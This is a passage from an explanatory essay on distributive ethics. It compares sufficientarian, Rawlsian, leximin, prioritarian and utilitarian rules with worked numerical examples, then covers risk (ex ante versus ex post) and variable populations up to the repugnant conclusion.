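They then show that a group with an odd number of voters can choose among these standards by majority vote without giving anyone a reason to misstate their view. The proof assumes that people prefer standards closer to their own favourite. On a single scale, the method selects the middle proposal. If five people propose 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the line is 5, and the person who wants 9 can't raise it by asking for 10. People may still have reasons to understate how well off they are in the later assessment of who falls below the line.

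### Groups that chose a floor

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested in the laboratory which rule people would choose without knowing their own position. They presented the main results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five, mostly students in North America and Poland, studied four ways of distributing income:

- the highest possible lowest income, which they associated with Rawls
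- the highest average income
- the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a floor
- the highest average, provided that the gap between top and bottom stayed within a limit.

The groups discussed these rules and had to agree unanimously on one. Each member then drew an income at random from a distribution that fitted the group's choice and received real money in proportion to that income. About 78% of the groups chose to maximize average income with a floor, and about 12% chose to maximize the average without one. Hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income.

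These results are evidence against the claim that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose maximin, at least for incomes on this scale. They are weaker evidence for sufficientarianism, because maximising the average subject to a floor is different from giving absolute priority to people below a threshold. The floor rule compares only outcomes in which everyone reaches the floor. In the four-person example, it selects A with a floor of 1, B with a floor of 2 and D with a floor of 3. With a floor of 4, no option qualifies and the rule gives no answer, whereas absolute priority would still favour the option that does most for people below the threshold.

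The menu also lacked a prioritarian sum, so participants who wanted to balance the average against the lowest incomes, without putting either first, may have chosen a floor as the nearest substitute. A utilitarian might also want an income floor, since money benefits people most when they have little. Because participants' own payments depended on the draw, some may have chosen the floor as insurance for themselves.

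## Should the worst off always come first?

Hardly any of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose Rawls's view, which is narrower than maximin as defined in this comparison. His "difference principle" permits social and economic inequalities only if they do the most for the least advantaged.

| | Rawls's difference principle | Maximin for wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | a society's basic institutions, such as its property law and tax system | any outcomes |
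| What it counts | "primary goods" such as income and opportunity, which are useful whatever a person wants from life | wellbeing |
| Who comes first | the least advantaged group | the worst-off individual |
| What comes before it | equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity | nothing |

Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, stresses that the principle applies to the choice of institutions, not to each decision about who gets what.

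### Rawls's reasons

Rawls thought maximin was a reasonable rule for choosing behind the veil of ignorance for three reasons. The choosers have no basis for assigning probabilities, they care very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures, and the alternatives could leave them in a position they could hardly accept.

Arrow calls the dispute over probabilities unresolved. He is more critical of the idea that people should be extremely cautious because their whole lives are at stake. Harsanyi and Vickrey had already measured utility in a way that reflects people's caution, so Rawls needs a reason for adding more caution.

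The other two features support a different rule. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, a chapter critical of Rawls, points out that, read literally, they describe people who want one particular amount of primary goods and have no use for less or more. Such people would be just as content with a floor at that amount, because they have no reason to raise the minimum beyond it.

Rawls later relied less on the veil. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he insisted that his principle of fair distribution is "very different" from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, and offered reasons that don't depend on that rule. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he appealed to reciprocity. According to Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), Rawls's reciprocity argument starts from an equal division of income and wealth when measuring everyone's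 gains, because gains measured from an unjust starting point would reflect past inequalities in bargaining power.

Suppose an equal division gives two groups 10 each, and three sets of institutions would give them (14, 16), (13, 30) or (9, 40). The equal-division benchmark counts against (9, 40), which leaves one group with less than 10. Both groups gain under the other two, so to prefer (14, 16), Rawls also needs the claim that the better-off group may not rise from 16 to 30 if the worse-off group loses 1. The better-off group can object that his principle deprives it of 14 so that the worse-off group can have 1 more.

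### Hammond's equity axiom

Peter Hammond's equity axiom is the same claim applied to individuals and their wellbeing. When two people's interests conflict, the axiom always favors the one who is worse off under both options, so even a move from (1, 9) to (1.01, 1.02) counts as an improvement.

The axiom covers only conflicts between two people, but combined with Pareto, anonymity and transitivity, it determines how to resolve conflicts among any number of people. The four-person example illustrates this with option A, (1, 4, 9, 10), and option D, (3, 4, 6, 9).

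1. Start from A. Raise the first person from 1 to 1.5 and lower the fourth from 10 to 8. By the axiom, (1.5, 4, 9, 8) is better than A.
2. Raise the first person from 1.5 to 2 and lower the third from 9 to 5.5. By the axiom again, (2, 4, 5.5, 8) is better still.
3. D gives three people more than this and nobody less, so by Pareto it is better than both, and better than A.

Each step uses part of the first person's gain to lower the wellbeing of one better-off person. Since these parts can be as small as we like, a gain of 0.01 is enough to lower the wellbeing of a million people, one after another. If the worst-off people are tied, the same argument applies to the second worst off, and so on, which gives leximin.

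A defender of leximin can point out that when the rule raises the lowest level of wellbeing, everyone who loses is still better off than the worst-off person would otherwise have been. This is a real answer to someone who complains about losing, but it doesn't explain why the size of the loss should never matter.

### Arrow's patients and Harsanyi's

Arrow imagined medical procedures that keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and are so expensive that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require these procedures. Rawls replied that such conflicts won't arise in practice because societies are "close-knit". He argued that higher rewards for the better off pay for training and encourage better work, which also helps the worst off. Arrow thought this clearly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and the top rate of income tax at the same time.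 He added that if Rawls were right, maximin and the sum would recommend the same policies, so the choice between them would make no practical difference.

Harsanyi described a case in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy. The second has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. If the drug would raise the first patient's wellbeing from 3 to 8 and the second's from 2 to 2.1, the second patient gets the drug under leximin.

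The verdict can change if wellbeing levels describe whole lives. If the cancer patient is eighty and has lived well, and the other patient is twenty, the younger one may be worse off overall without the drug, and leximin then gives the same verdict as Harsanyi. But Reichlin reports that Tännsjö rejects leximin partly because it puts the young first even when an elderly patient would benefit more from treatment.

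Rawls held that priority for the worst off follows from Kant's principle of treating people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi answered that refusing someone a scarce drug doesn't use them as a means. If it did, giving the drug to the cancer patient would wrong the other patient even more.

Rawls also replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't apply to how doctors treat their patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He asked how many people must be involved before moral principles are supposed to change, and pointed out that a country must also decide whether its health budget should favour the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. His question misses Rawls's point, which concerns institutions rather than the number of people affected. The health budget example is harder to dismiss, because the rules by which a country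 funds health care are themselves institutions.

Harsanyi did allow maximin a practical role in work on taxation, where it requires less detailed comparisons between people than utilitarianism does. For example, if a study based on maximin puts the best top rate of income tax at 50%, a utilitarian can infer that the rate should be no higher.

### One person who absorbs the budget

The objection also applies outside medicine. Suppose an agency has 100 units of money to spend. One person is at wellbeing level 1 and would gain 0.01 for each unit spent on them. Another 999 people are at level 3, and each would gain 0.5 for each unit spent on them.

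| Rule | Units for the first person | First person's level | Total gain of the other 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 3 | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 5 | 39 | 1.39 | 31 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 10 | 100 | 2 | 0 |
| Leximin | 100 | 2 | 0 |

Leximin raises the first person by 1 and forgoes 50 points elsewhere. A prioritarian with a power function spends the first unit on this person only if

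0.01 × 1^(−γ) > 0.5 × 3^(−γ)

which means that 3^γ must exceed 50, so γ must exceed ln 50 / ln 3, or about 3.6. That is slightly above the range implied by Cooper and colleagues' gambles. The person's weight falls as they improve, so spending the whole budget on them takes a γ above about 9.6.

With 200 units, the first person would reach 3, and leximin would then start to help everybody. But if the treatment had diminishing returns, with each 100 units closing half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 2.5, the person would keep benefiting without ever catching up with the others. Leximin would then spend the whole budget on them, however large it was. Reichlin quotes Tännsjö's conclusion that this possibility is "not acceptable".

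### Deaths and headaches

Leximin doesn't add up losses across people, which looks more plausible when each loss is tiny. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross argued that some large number of mild headaches is worse than one person's death. Many people disagree, and leximin also implies that no number of headaches is worse, provided that the person who dies would be worse off than anybody with a headache.

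The argument for Norcross's conclusion is a series of comparisons between harms. One death is less bad than a great many slightly smaller harms, each of those is less bad than a great many harms that are slightly smaller again, and so on down to headaches. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these comparisons or the transitivity of "worse than".

Leximin rejects every link. Suppose everybody is at 9, and an agent must let either one person fall to 1 or a million people fall to 1.01. Leximin lets the million fall. If the worst-off person is the one with the headache, and curing it would raise that person from 1 to 1.01, leximin requires the cure even if a million other people fall from 9 to 2. Most people who side with the dying person against the headaches would reject both verdicts, so they need a rule that limits aggregation without ruling it out.

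### Groups, thresholds and resources

One repair follows Rawls in putting a group first. Suppose the agency maximises the total wellbeing of the 100 worst-off people. Spending the budget on the person at level 1 raises this total by 1. Spreading it over the other 999 people raises each of them by 0.05, and since 99 of them belong to the group, its total rises by almost 5. The worst-off person therefore gets nothing. The rule avoids absorption by adding up gains within the group, but this means it can leave that person without help, much as the utilitarian sum does. The result also depends on the size of the group, since the person at level 1 gets the whole budget if the group has 20 members and none if it has 21.

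Another repair limits absolute priority to people below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, the agency spends 50 units raising the first person to it and the other 50 on everybody else. The first person still gets all 100 units if the threshold is anywhere from 2 to 3. Someone who gains a little from every unit but can never reach the threshold would also take the whole budget, however large.

Counting resources instead of wellbeing stops the absorption completely. If all thousand people have the same income, the person at level 1 isn't the least advantaged and has no special claim. Likewise, Harsanyi's cancer patient comes first only if also poor. But this works only because the measure leaves out illness and disability. If Ada and Ben each have 15,000 pounds, they count as equals, even though Ada's disability halves what she gets out of any income. Sen made this objection to Rawls's primary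 goods.

### Two tyrannies

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show why a moderate limit on aggregation is hard to find. The sum and every prioritarian rule allow the "tyranny of aggregation", in which tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. Leximin requires the "tyranny of non-aggregation", in which a tiny gain to the worst off justifies substantial sacrifices by any number of well-off people. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics*, report that a majority of participants in their questionnaire study rejected both.

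The difficulty comes from a condition called replication invariance, under which copying everybody the same number of times never changes a ranking. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, illustrate the conflict with two judgements:

- A gain of at least 2 for a worst-off person below level 10 outweighs a loss of 1 for each of any number of best-off people above level 80.
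- In a group of five, gains of at least 50 for four people outweigh a loss of less than 5 for the fifth.

Suppose a population has 100 people at 0 and 400 at 200. By the first judgement, raising one of the 100 to 3 is an improvement even if each of the 400 loses 1. A hundred such improvements leave 100 people at 3 and 400 at 100. But by the second judgement, (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) is better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). Copying both lists a hundred times gives the starting point and the end point, so the starting point was better than the end point.

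Some rules escape by dropping replication invariance. The geometric Gini rule gives the best-off person a weight of 1 and doubles the weight for each person below, so the worst-off person outweighs everyone else combined. With a thousand people, the agency would have to spend its whole budget on the person at level 1, because nobody else forgoes more than about 0.05 points. If only nine other people could share the 50 points, the rule would favour them. It ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. Two identical towns following the rule could therefore choose the same policy and have to reverse it when they merge. Fleurbaey and colleagues doubt that this approach is promising, though they allow that inequality might be more alarming in a larger population.

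Others compare complaints, an approach that Fleurbaey and colleagues trace to Nagel and Scanlon. Each person's complaint about an option is what they lose by it, with extra weight if they are badly off, and the better option is the one whose largest complaint is smaller. The number of people with complaints doesn't matter, so Jones is rescued from the transmitter room. But the comparisons can form a cycle. If complaints are differences in square roots, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15).

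Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, asks how many people must gain before their gains can outweigh one person's small loss. If the answer is a fixed number, such as 1,000, the conflict arises even without replication invariance. If it is a share of the population, such as 60%, a consistent rule exists, although it too must violate replication invariance. A share-based rule suits national policies that affect nearly everybody, but it guarantees nothing to a thousand patients in a country of fifty million, however much each would gain.

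Sakamoto also shows that a moderate principle, combined with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance, implies leximin, an extreme rule. The principle is that for every gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss so small that any number of better-off people should bear it for the sake of that gain.

### Ranking needs instead of people

In *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026) give some kinds of need absolute priority over others. A planner ranks several measures of wellbeing and compares options by the population's total on the first, using the second only to break ties, then the third, and so on. If the first measure covers health and nutrition and the second covers self-fulfilment, the planner may give some people less food to provide medicine for the sick, but not to provide art classes.

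One objection to leximin uses the example of a worst-off person who survives on 400 grams of rice a day. Under leximin, no amount of food for millions of other people could justify reducing this to 390 grams. Many readers will probably find this priority exaggerated. An alternative rule allows the trade, though it includes leximin as a special case, in which it uses an infinite series of measures that each record whether a person has reached a certain level of wellbeing.

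The rule prevents absorption only within a category. If the agency's money would buy better health for all thousand people, the 999 get it. If it would buy health for the person at level 1 and education for everybody else, that person still absorbs the budget. Summing within a category also brings back the tyranny of aggregation, unless the measure gives little credit for extra food to people who already eat well. Two policies will almost never tie exactly on a finely graded measure of health, so the order of the remaining categories matters little and self-fulfilment would hardly ever influence a decision. A planner can avoid this by making the first measure a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person has enough to eat, but it then becomes a headcount of people who have enough.

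### Leximin without a score

Software that searches for the best option usually needs a single number to maximise, but no such number can represent leximin's ranking if wellbeing can take any value on a continuous scale.

1. For every level x, the list (x, x + 2) must score higher than (x, x + 1), so there is a gap between their scores.
2. If y is higher than x, then (y, y + 1) must score higher than (x, x + 2). The gaps for different levels therefore can't overlap.
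3. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level would have a fraction of its own. But one can list all fractions as a first, a second, a third and so on, and no such list can include every point on a continuous line. There aren't enough fractions to go round.

The problem disappears when wellbeing is measured in whole numbers from 0 to 10. With four people, weights of 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 from worst off to best off reproduce leximin exactly, because each weight is eleven times the next. Option D scores 4,552, B 3,243, C 2,011 and A 1,924. But with a thousand people, the largest weight has more than a thousand digits. An ordinary computer number keeps about 16 digits, enough to record only the fifteen or so worst-off people.

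On a continuous scale, steep rank weights can only approximate leximin. If each weight is a tenth of the one before, the four options are still ranked as they are under leximin, but a gain of 0.05 for the worst-off person no longer outweighs a loss of 1 for the second worst off. A prioritarian sum with a high γ also approximates leximin but departs from it in extreme cases. At γ = 10, raising one person from 1 to 1.01 counts for less than raising about 1,800 people from 3 to 4. Leximin is hardest to accept in these cases, so a designer may prefer the approximation over leximin itself.

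One can apply leximin exactly in successive rounds. As Endriss describes it, one first raises the lowest level as far as possible, then raises the second lowest as far as possible without reducing the lowest, and so on. A population of a thousand may require a thousand rounds. Each round also depends on tiny differences, so an error in the lowest score can eliminate the best option in the first round. Treating differences below 0.01 as ties, to guard against such errors, can make pairwise choices circular. For example, (1, 9) beats (1.009, 8), which beats (1.018, 7), which beats (1, 9).

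## How should the rules treat risk?

So far, every option has led to a known list of wellbeing levels. Most real decisions are gambles, and a rule that ranks lists doesn't yet rank gambles. Suppose Carlie and Dave are the whole population, and an agent can either put both at 50 for certain or toss a coin. Heads puts Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20, and tails does the reverse.

By the Pigou-Dalton principle, (50, 50) is better than either result of the toss. But the toss gives each person an even chance of 80 or 20, which averages 50, so neither person seems to gain from the certain option. A utilitarian gets the same total whether they add up wellbeing before or after averaging over heads and tails, but the order matters when g is concave.

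### Three extensions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three ways to extend a prioritarian rule to gambles. All three use the probability p of each "state", a way the uncertain facts could turn out, such as a coin landing heads.

The ex post rule scores the result in each state and averages the scores:

p₁ × (sum of g(w) in state 1) + p₂ × (sum of g(w) in state 2) + …

The ex ante rule first works out each person's expected wellbeing Eᵢ, the average over the states, and then applies g:

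g(E₁) + g(E₂) + … + g(Eₙ)

The expected-equivalent rule replaces the result in each state with its "equally distributed equivalent". This is the level e, used earlier to measure inequality, at which the result would be equally good if everyone were at e. The rule then averages these levels:

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

With square roots, (80, 20) scores 13.42, the same as (45, 45), so its equivalent is 45.

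| Option | Expected sum | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss between (80, 20) and (20, 80) | 100 | 13.42 | 14.14 | 45 |
| (50, 50) for certain | 100 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 50 |
| (49, 49) for certain | 98 | 14.00 | 14.00 | 49 |
| (80, 20) for certain | 100 | 13.42 | 13.42 | 45 |

Only the ex ante rule ranks the coin toss above giving Carlie the 80. Many people would consider the toss fairer, and the economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi's approach in 1967.

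### Better in every state, or better for everyone

Two principles conflict in the (49, 49) row. Under state dominance, an option is better if its result is better in every state. The square-root rule ranks (49, 49) above both (80, 20) and (20, 80), so (49, 49) is better under state dominance. Under ex ante Pareto, the toss is better because each person's expected wellbeing is 50 rather than 49.

The ex post and expected-equivalent rules follow state dominance here and violate ex ante Pareto. The ex ante rule does the opposite, so an official who follows it will toss the coin even though they will rank either result below the (49, 49) they turned down.

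No other rule that satisfies Pigou-Dalton can avoid the conflict. Any such rule ranks (50, 50) above both results of the toss, so by state dominance the certain option is better. But each person's prospects are equally good under the two options, so ex ante Pareto in its full form implies that the options are equally good, which is a contradiction. If the rule is also continuous, the certain option remains better when both people get slightly less than 50, even though it is then worse for everyone in expectation.

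A prioritarian can reply that Carlie and Dave would agree to the toss only because neither knows how the coin will land. The agent already knows that one of them will end up at 20, and that this person would object if they knew they would be the one. Holtug goes further and judges choices by their actual results. He thinks probabilities matter only to the separate question of which decision procedure would bring about the best results.

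### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Utilitarianism satisfies both principles, and a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that no other rule does under the following assumptions. He assumed that each person's ranking of gambles and society's ranking both maximise expected utility, and that society's ranking respects ex ante Pareto. Society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Anonymity makes the weights equal. If a prospect is also exactly as good for a person as its expected wellbeing, a premise philosophers call Bernoulli, the sum of utilities becomes the sum of wellbeing.

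Given all these premises, a short proof can start from option A of the four-person example, (1, 4, 9, 10).

1. Imagine a lottery with four equally likely results, in which the four people rotate through the four levels. Everyone's expected wellbeing is 6.
2. By ex ante Pareto, the lottery is exactly as good as everyone at 6 for certain.
3. By anonymity, all four results are as good as A, so the lottery is as good as A too.
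4. A is therefore as good as everyone at 6. In the same way, option B is as good as everyone at 5.75, so A is better than B.

The same steps work for any list. State dominance is enough for the third step, so the argument doesn't need all of expected utility theory. If A were better than everyone being at 6, every result of the lottery would be too, so the lottery would be better as well.

This is the strongest formal argument for the sum. Its premises concern only rational choice under risk and respect for each person's prospects, and many people who care about distribution accept both. Difference Comparison, by contrast, assumed that only the size of a gain counts, and Harsanyi's other argument relies on a veil of ignorance. Prioritarians have to reject one of the premises here. They can point out that utilitarians have to give up a principle too, since the sum violates Pigou-Dalton even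 when there is no risk.

### Denying that prospects are worth their average

Another way out is to reject Bernoulli, much as Sen and others rejected the last step of Harsanyi's veil argument. Suppose a prospect's value is the expected value of h(w), where h is concave, so a possible loss counts for more than an equal possible gain.

If h is the square root, the toss is worth as much to Carlie as 45 for certain. A certain 49 is then a better prospect for both her and Dave, so the ex post rule satisfies ex ante Pareto. The utilitarian rule now violates ex ante Pareto, because it ranks the toss above (49, 49) by 100 to 98. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but it now yields the sum of h(w), which is a prioritarian rule.

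The escape works only if g and h match. Suppose Carlie and Dave are less cautious, and the toss is worth 48 to each. The ex post rule with square roots still ranks (47, 47) above the toss, which is worse for both of them. A prioritarian must therefore claim that the right priority between people equals the right caution within one life. Most participants in Cooper and colleagues' study were more cautious for society than for themselves, which suggests they would not accept that claim. And if the two do match, Broome can ask again why h(w) isn't the correct measure of wellbeing.

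### One patient or two

If the ex post rule keeps Bernoulli, it faces a different objection. *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) develops this objection by comparing a one-person case with a two-person case. In the encyclopedia's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and she must start treatment before anyone knows which.

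| Treatment for | Level if severe | Level if slight | Expected wellbeing | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

The ex post rule with square roots favours treating the severe impairment, although this lowers Anandi's expected wellbeing and affects nobody else. A γ below about 0.38 would reverse this result, but any concave g gives the same kind of result in a case with closer numbers.

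In the second case, it is certain that Bernard will have the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. Treatment can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10, so the possible results are (4, 7) and (2, 10). The square roots add up to 4.65 and 4.58, exactly twice Anandi's values, and the rule must therefore decide both cases the same way.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the cases differ. Anandi can reasonably risk a worse result for the chance of a better one, because both are possible futures of hers. Bernard and Chimwala have competing claims, and Chimwala's larger gain does nothing for Bernard. They argue that a rule that treats the two cases alike ignores the separateness of persons. An egalitarian can distinguish the cases, since inequality requires at least two people.

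*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) argues that this charge is backwards, because prioritarianism is itself a response to the separateness of persons and at most disregards the unity of one person's life. This seems right about Bernard, who gets priority because Chimwala's gain can't compensate him. But it doesn't explain Anandi's treatment, and prioritarians have offered several replies on that point.

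Adler, Holtug and Andrew Williams have suggested restricting the rule to conflicts between people, so that Anandi's expected wellbeing decides her treatment when no one else is affected. But then a tiny conflict can have a large effect. If treating the slight impairment would also lower a bystander from 50 to 49.99, the rule applies again and Anandi gets the other treatment. She loses half a unit of expected wellbeing to spare the bystander a loss of a hundredth of a unit.

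Parfit proposed a hybrid in 2012 that includes both the ex post and the ex ante rule. One simple way to combine them is to average their scores. Anandi then gets treatment for the slight impairment, by 2.37 to 2.33, and Bernard still comes before Chimwala. But this version violates both principles in the coin toss case, where the toss scores 13.78. It ranks (49, 49), which scores 14.00, above the toss, although the toss gives both people better prospects. It also ranks the toss above (47, 47), which scores 13.71, although either result of the toss is worse than (47, 47).

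Other prioritarians accept the result. Holtug's case of Friedrich, whose benefit matters more in the worse of his two possible lives, supports them. They can add that the good future Anandi might have had doesn't compensate her if she becomes severely impaired. Still, a doctor who acts on this view chooses what is worse for Anandi in expectation, and does so for her sake alone. Someone who would choose cautiously for her anyway, as Buchak would for the acquaintance with the sore shoulder, has a reason that doesn't depend on priority.

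### When everyone shares the same fate

The defence that people agree to a gamble only because they don't know who will lose fails when they all win or lose together. Suppose a coin toss puts both Carlie and Dave at 90 or both at 10. The ex post rule with square roots ranks 41 each for certain above this gamble, although each person's expected wellbeing from the gamble is 50 and neither can end up worse off than the other. The concave g was meant to give priority to the worse off, but here it only makes the rule averse to risk.

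Marc Fleurbaey proposed the expected-equivalent rule in 2010 partly to avoid this. The rule values the shared gamble at 50 and so ranks it above giving each person 41. But it violates separability. Suppose Ann holds a ticket that gives her a wellbeing of 2 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and Bob can choose between a ticket like hers and one that gives him 2 on tails and 0 on heads.

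| Bob's ticket | Heads | Tails | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays on heads | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| pays on tails | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1.41 | 2 | 0.5 |

The expected-equivalent rule favours the ticket that matches Ann's. If hers won on tails, the rule would favour tails for Bob, even though his choice doesn't affect her. Adler and colleagues count this against the rule, because Bob's own prospects are the same with either ticket. In the rule's defence, matching tickets rule out inequality, but they also create a chance that everyone ends up at 0, so they aren't obviously better.

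The dependence on bystanders also makes the rule a weaker response to Otsuka and Voorhoeve. If Anandi is the whole population, the rule favours treating the slight impairment. If the population also includes one person at 100, whom neither treatment affects, the rule favours treating the severe impairment, by 37.99 to 37.94.

### What Adler and colleagues prove

Adler and colleagues show that anyone who accepts five conditions must use the ex post rule. Three are strong Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and continuity, which apply to outcomes that are certain or are already familiar. The fourth is that society's ranking maximises expected utility. The fifth extends separability to gambles, so that people whose wellbeing in each state is the same under both options don't affect how the options are ranked, even if nobody knows what their wellbeing will be.

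Expected utility alone allows an agent to take the prioritarian total in each state, transform it by any increasing function, and then average. The expected-equivalent rule uses such a transformation. The last condition, separability for gambles, forces the transformation to be a straight line, which leaves the ex post rule. Adler and colleagues defend this condition with a version of the Egyptology objection.

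They also prove that no rule can satisfy this separability condition together with two others. The first is that gambles in which everybody shares the same fate are equally good if they give everyone the same expected wellbeing. The second is that equalising wellbeing within each state is better when the totals stay the same. The ex post rule violates the first condition, the ex ante rule violates the second, and the expected-equivalent rule violates separability.

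Risk creates a further problem for absolute priority below a threshold. The ex post version of the threshold rule first compares expected shortfalls, with g applied to wellbeing levels, and uses wellbeing above the line only to break ties. Suppose 5 is enough, and the choice is between everyone being at 5 for certain and everyone having a one-in-a-million chance of 4.9 and otherwise being at 100. The rule selects the certain 5, because any risk of falling short outweighs any gain above the line. Adler and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of priority sometimes rejects a shared gamble that is better for everyone in expectation.

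They present sensitivity to small risks of destitution as a distinctive feature of the approach. In practice, these risks would decide almost every choice, since hardly any policy is certain to keep everybody above the line and exact ties in expected shortfall would be rare. Applying the threshold to expected wellbeing avoids this, but it can overlook serious risks. Somebody with a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of 10 has an expected wellbeing of 9, and would count as having enough.

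If society's ranking respects strong Pareto, absolute priority also prevents it from maximising expected utility, for the same reason that leximin has no numerical score. A sufficientarian can restore expected utility by ignoring all wellbeing above the line, which gives a rule that minimises expected shortfall.

### One policy for a thousand patients

A health service with a thousand patients like Anandi has to decide which treatment to buy for all of them. If their risks are independent, about 500 will develop the severe impairment, so the service can predict the final distribution almost exactly, but not each patient's place in it. If a single cause, such as the strain of a virus, determines which impairment they develop, they will all develop the same one. The table shows which impairment the service would treat under each rule if these patients were the whole population.

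| Rule | Anandi alone | 1,000 independent risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected sum | slight | slight | slight |
| Ex ante | slight | slight | slight |
| Ex post | severe | severe | severe |
| Expected equivalent | slight | severe | slight |

If the risks are independent, treating the slight impairment leaves about 500 people at 2 and 500 at 10, which repeats Bernard and Chimwala's case 500 times. Prioritarians who restrict their rule to conflicts between people have to decide whether this is such a conflict. Before the diagnoses, every patient has the same interest in the same treatment, but afterwards half of them would have been better off with the other treatment.

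The ex ante rule's choice can depend on whether the service knows which patients will develop which impairment. Suppose a test can show this, but the service can still buy only one treatment for everybody. Before the test, the rule selects treatment for the slight impairment. After the test, it selects treatment for the severe one, although the service has learned almost nothing about how many people will end up at each level of wellbeing. An official could therefore time the test to get the decision they wanted.

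An agent that follows the ex post rule would make the same decision before and after the test. But if Bernoulli is true, it buys a treatment that each of the thousand patients had reason to vote against. The disagreement matters most for large risks that people face once. When a person faces many small independent risks over a lifetime, good and bad luck largely cancel out, so their whole-life wellbeing is close to what they could have expected.

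## What do the rules say when the number of people can change?

So far, we have assumed that the same people exist whatever the agent chooses. But policies on family planning, migration or the climate can change how many people there are. The sum and the mean always rank outcomes the same way when n is fixed, but they can rank them differently when n changes. Suppose the person at 1 is missing from (1, 4, 6, 9).

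| Score | (1, 4, 6, 9) | (4, 6, 9) | Better without the person at 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 19 | no |
| Sum of square roots | 8.45 | 7.45 | no |
| Mean | 5 | 6.33 | yes |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | yes |
| Number below 5 (fewer is better) | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Total shortfall below 5 (less is better) | 5 | 1 | yes |

Four of the six scores improve when the worst-off person disappears, although the other three people gain nothing. Removing anyone below the mean raises it, so removing the person at 4 instead would also raise it, to 5.33. Under the headcount and the total shortfall, no world is better than an empty one, because an empty world has nobody who falls short. A sufficientarian could instead count the people who have enough, which gives the same ranking as the headcount when the population is fixed. That number stays at 2 when the worst-off person disappears. But this rule also ranks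 adding one person at 5 and a thousand in misery above adding nobody.

If wellbeing levels describe whole lives, people who die still count, and an early death usually lowers their level. Only people who are never born are left out. But if a government averages this year's survey answers, the mean rises when its unhappiest citizens die or emigrate, because they are no longer counted.

Migration can also lower the mean wellbeing of both countries without harming anybody. Suppose the person at 9 moves to a country where two people are at 12 and rises to 10, while everyone else's wellbeing stays the same. The first country's mean falls from 5 to 3.67, and the second's falls from 12 to 11.33.

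Removing the person at 1 lowers the sum only because 1 is above zero. If every level were 2 lower, that person would be at −1, and removing them would raise the sum from 12 to 13. Utilitarians can set zero anywhere when the population is fixed, but they need a true zero when its size varies. They usually set it at the level of a life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it.

Prioritarians also need g(0) = 0 if adding a life at zero is to leave the total unchanged, a condition that Adler (2009) adopts in *Future Generations*. The square root meets this condition, but the power form with γ = 2 doesn't, because g(w) is then −1/w and every additional life, however good, lowers the total. If we add a positive constant K to g, lives above 1/K raise the total, but lives between zero and 1/K still lower it. Brown (2007) argues in *Prioritarianism for variable populations* that the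 simplest form of prioritarianism is untenable when numbers vary, and proposes revised versions.

### The repugnant conclusion

By the sum, a population doesn't become better when someone whose life is worth living disappears. But the sum also implies that, however good the lives of ten billion people are, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, if the ten billion people have excellent lives at level 100, a population with lives at level 1, barely worth living, has a higher sum once it exceeds 1,000 billion people.

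Prioritarians reach it with fewer people. If N people are at a high level L, the number of people at a low level L* that would be exactly as good is

N × L / L* for the sum

N × g(L) / g(L*) for the prioritarian sum

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, so it takes one trillion people at level 1 to match ten billion at level 100. Total prioritarianism first applies an increasing, strictly concave function g to each person's wellbeing. If g(0) = 0, it always takes fewer people at level 1 to match the ten billion than under total utilitarianism. When g is the square root, 100 billion are enough.

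| Population | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 billion |
| 200 billion people at 1 | 200 billion | 200 billion |

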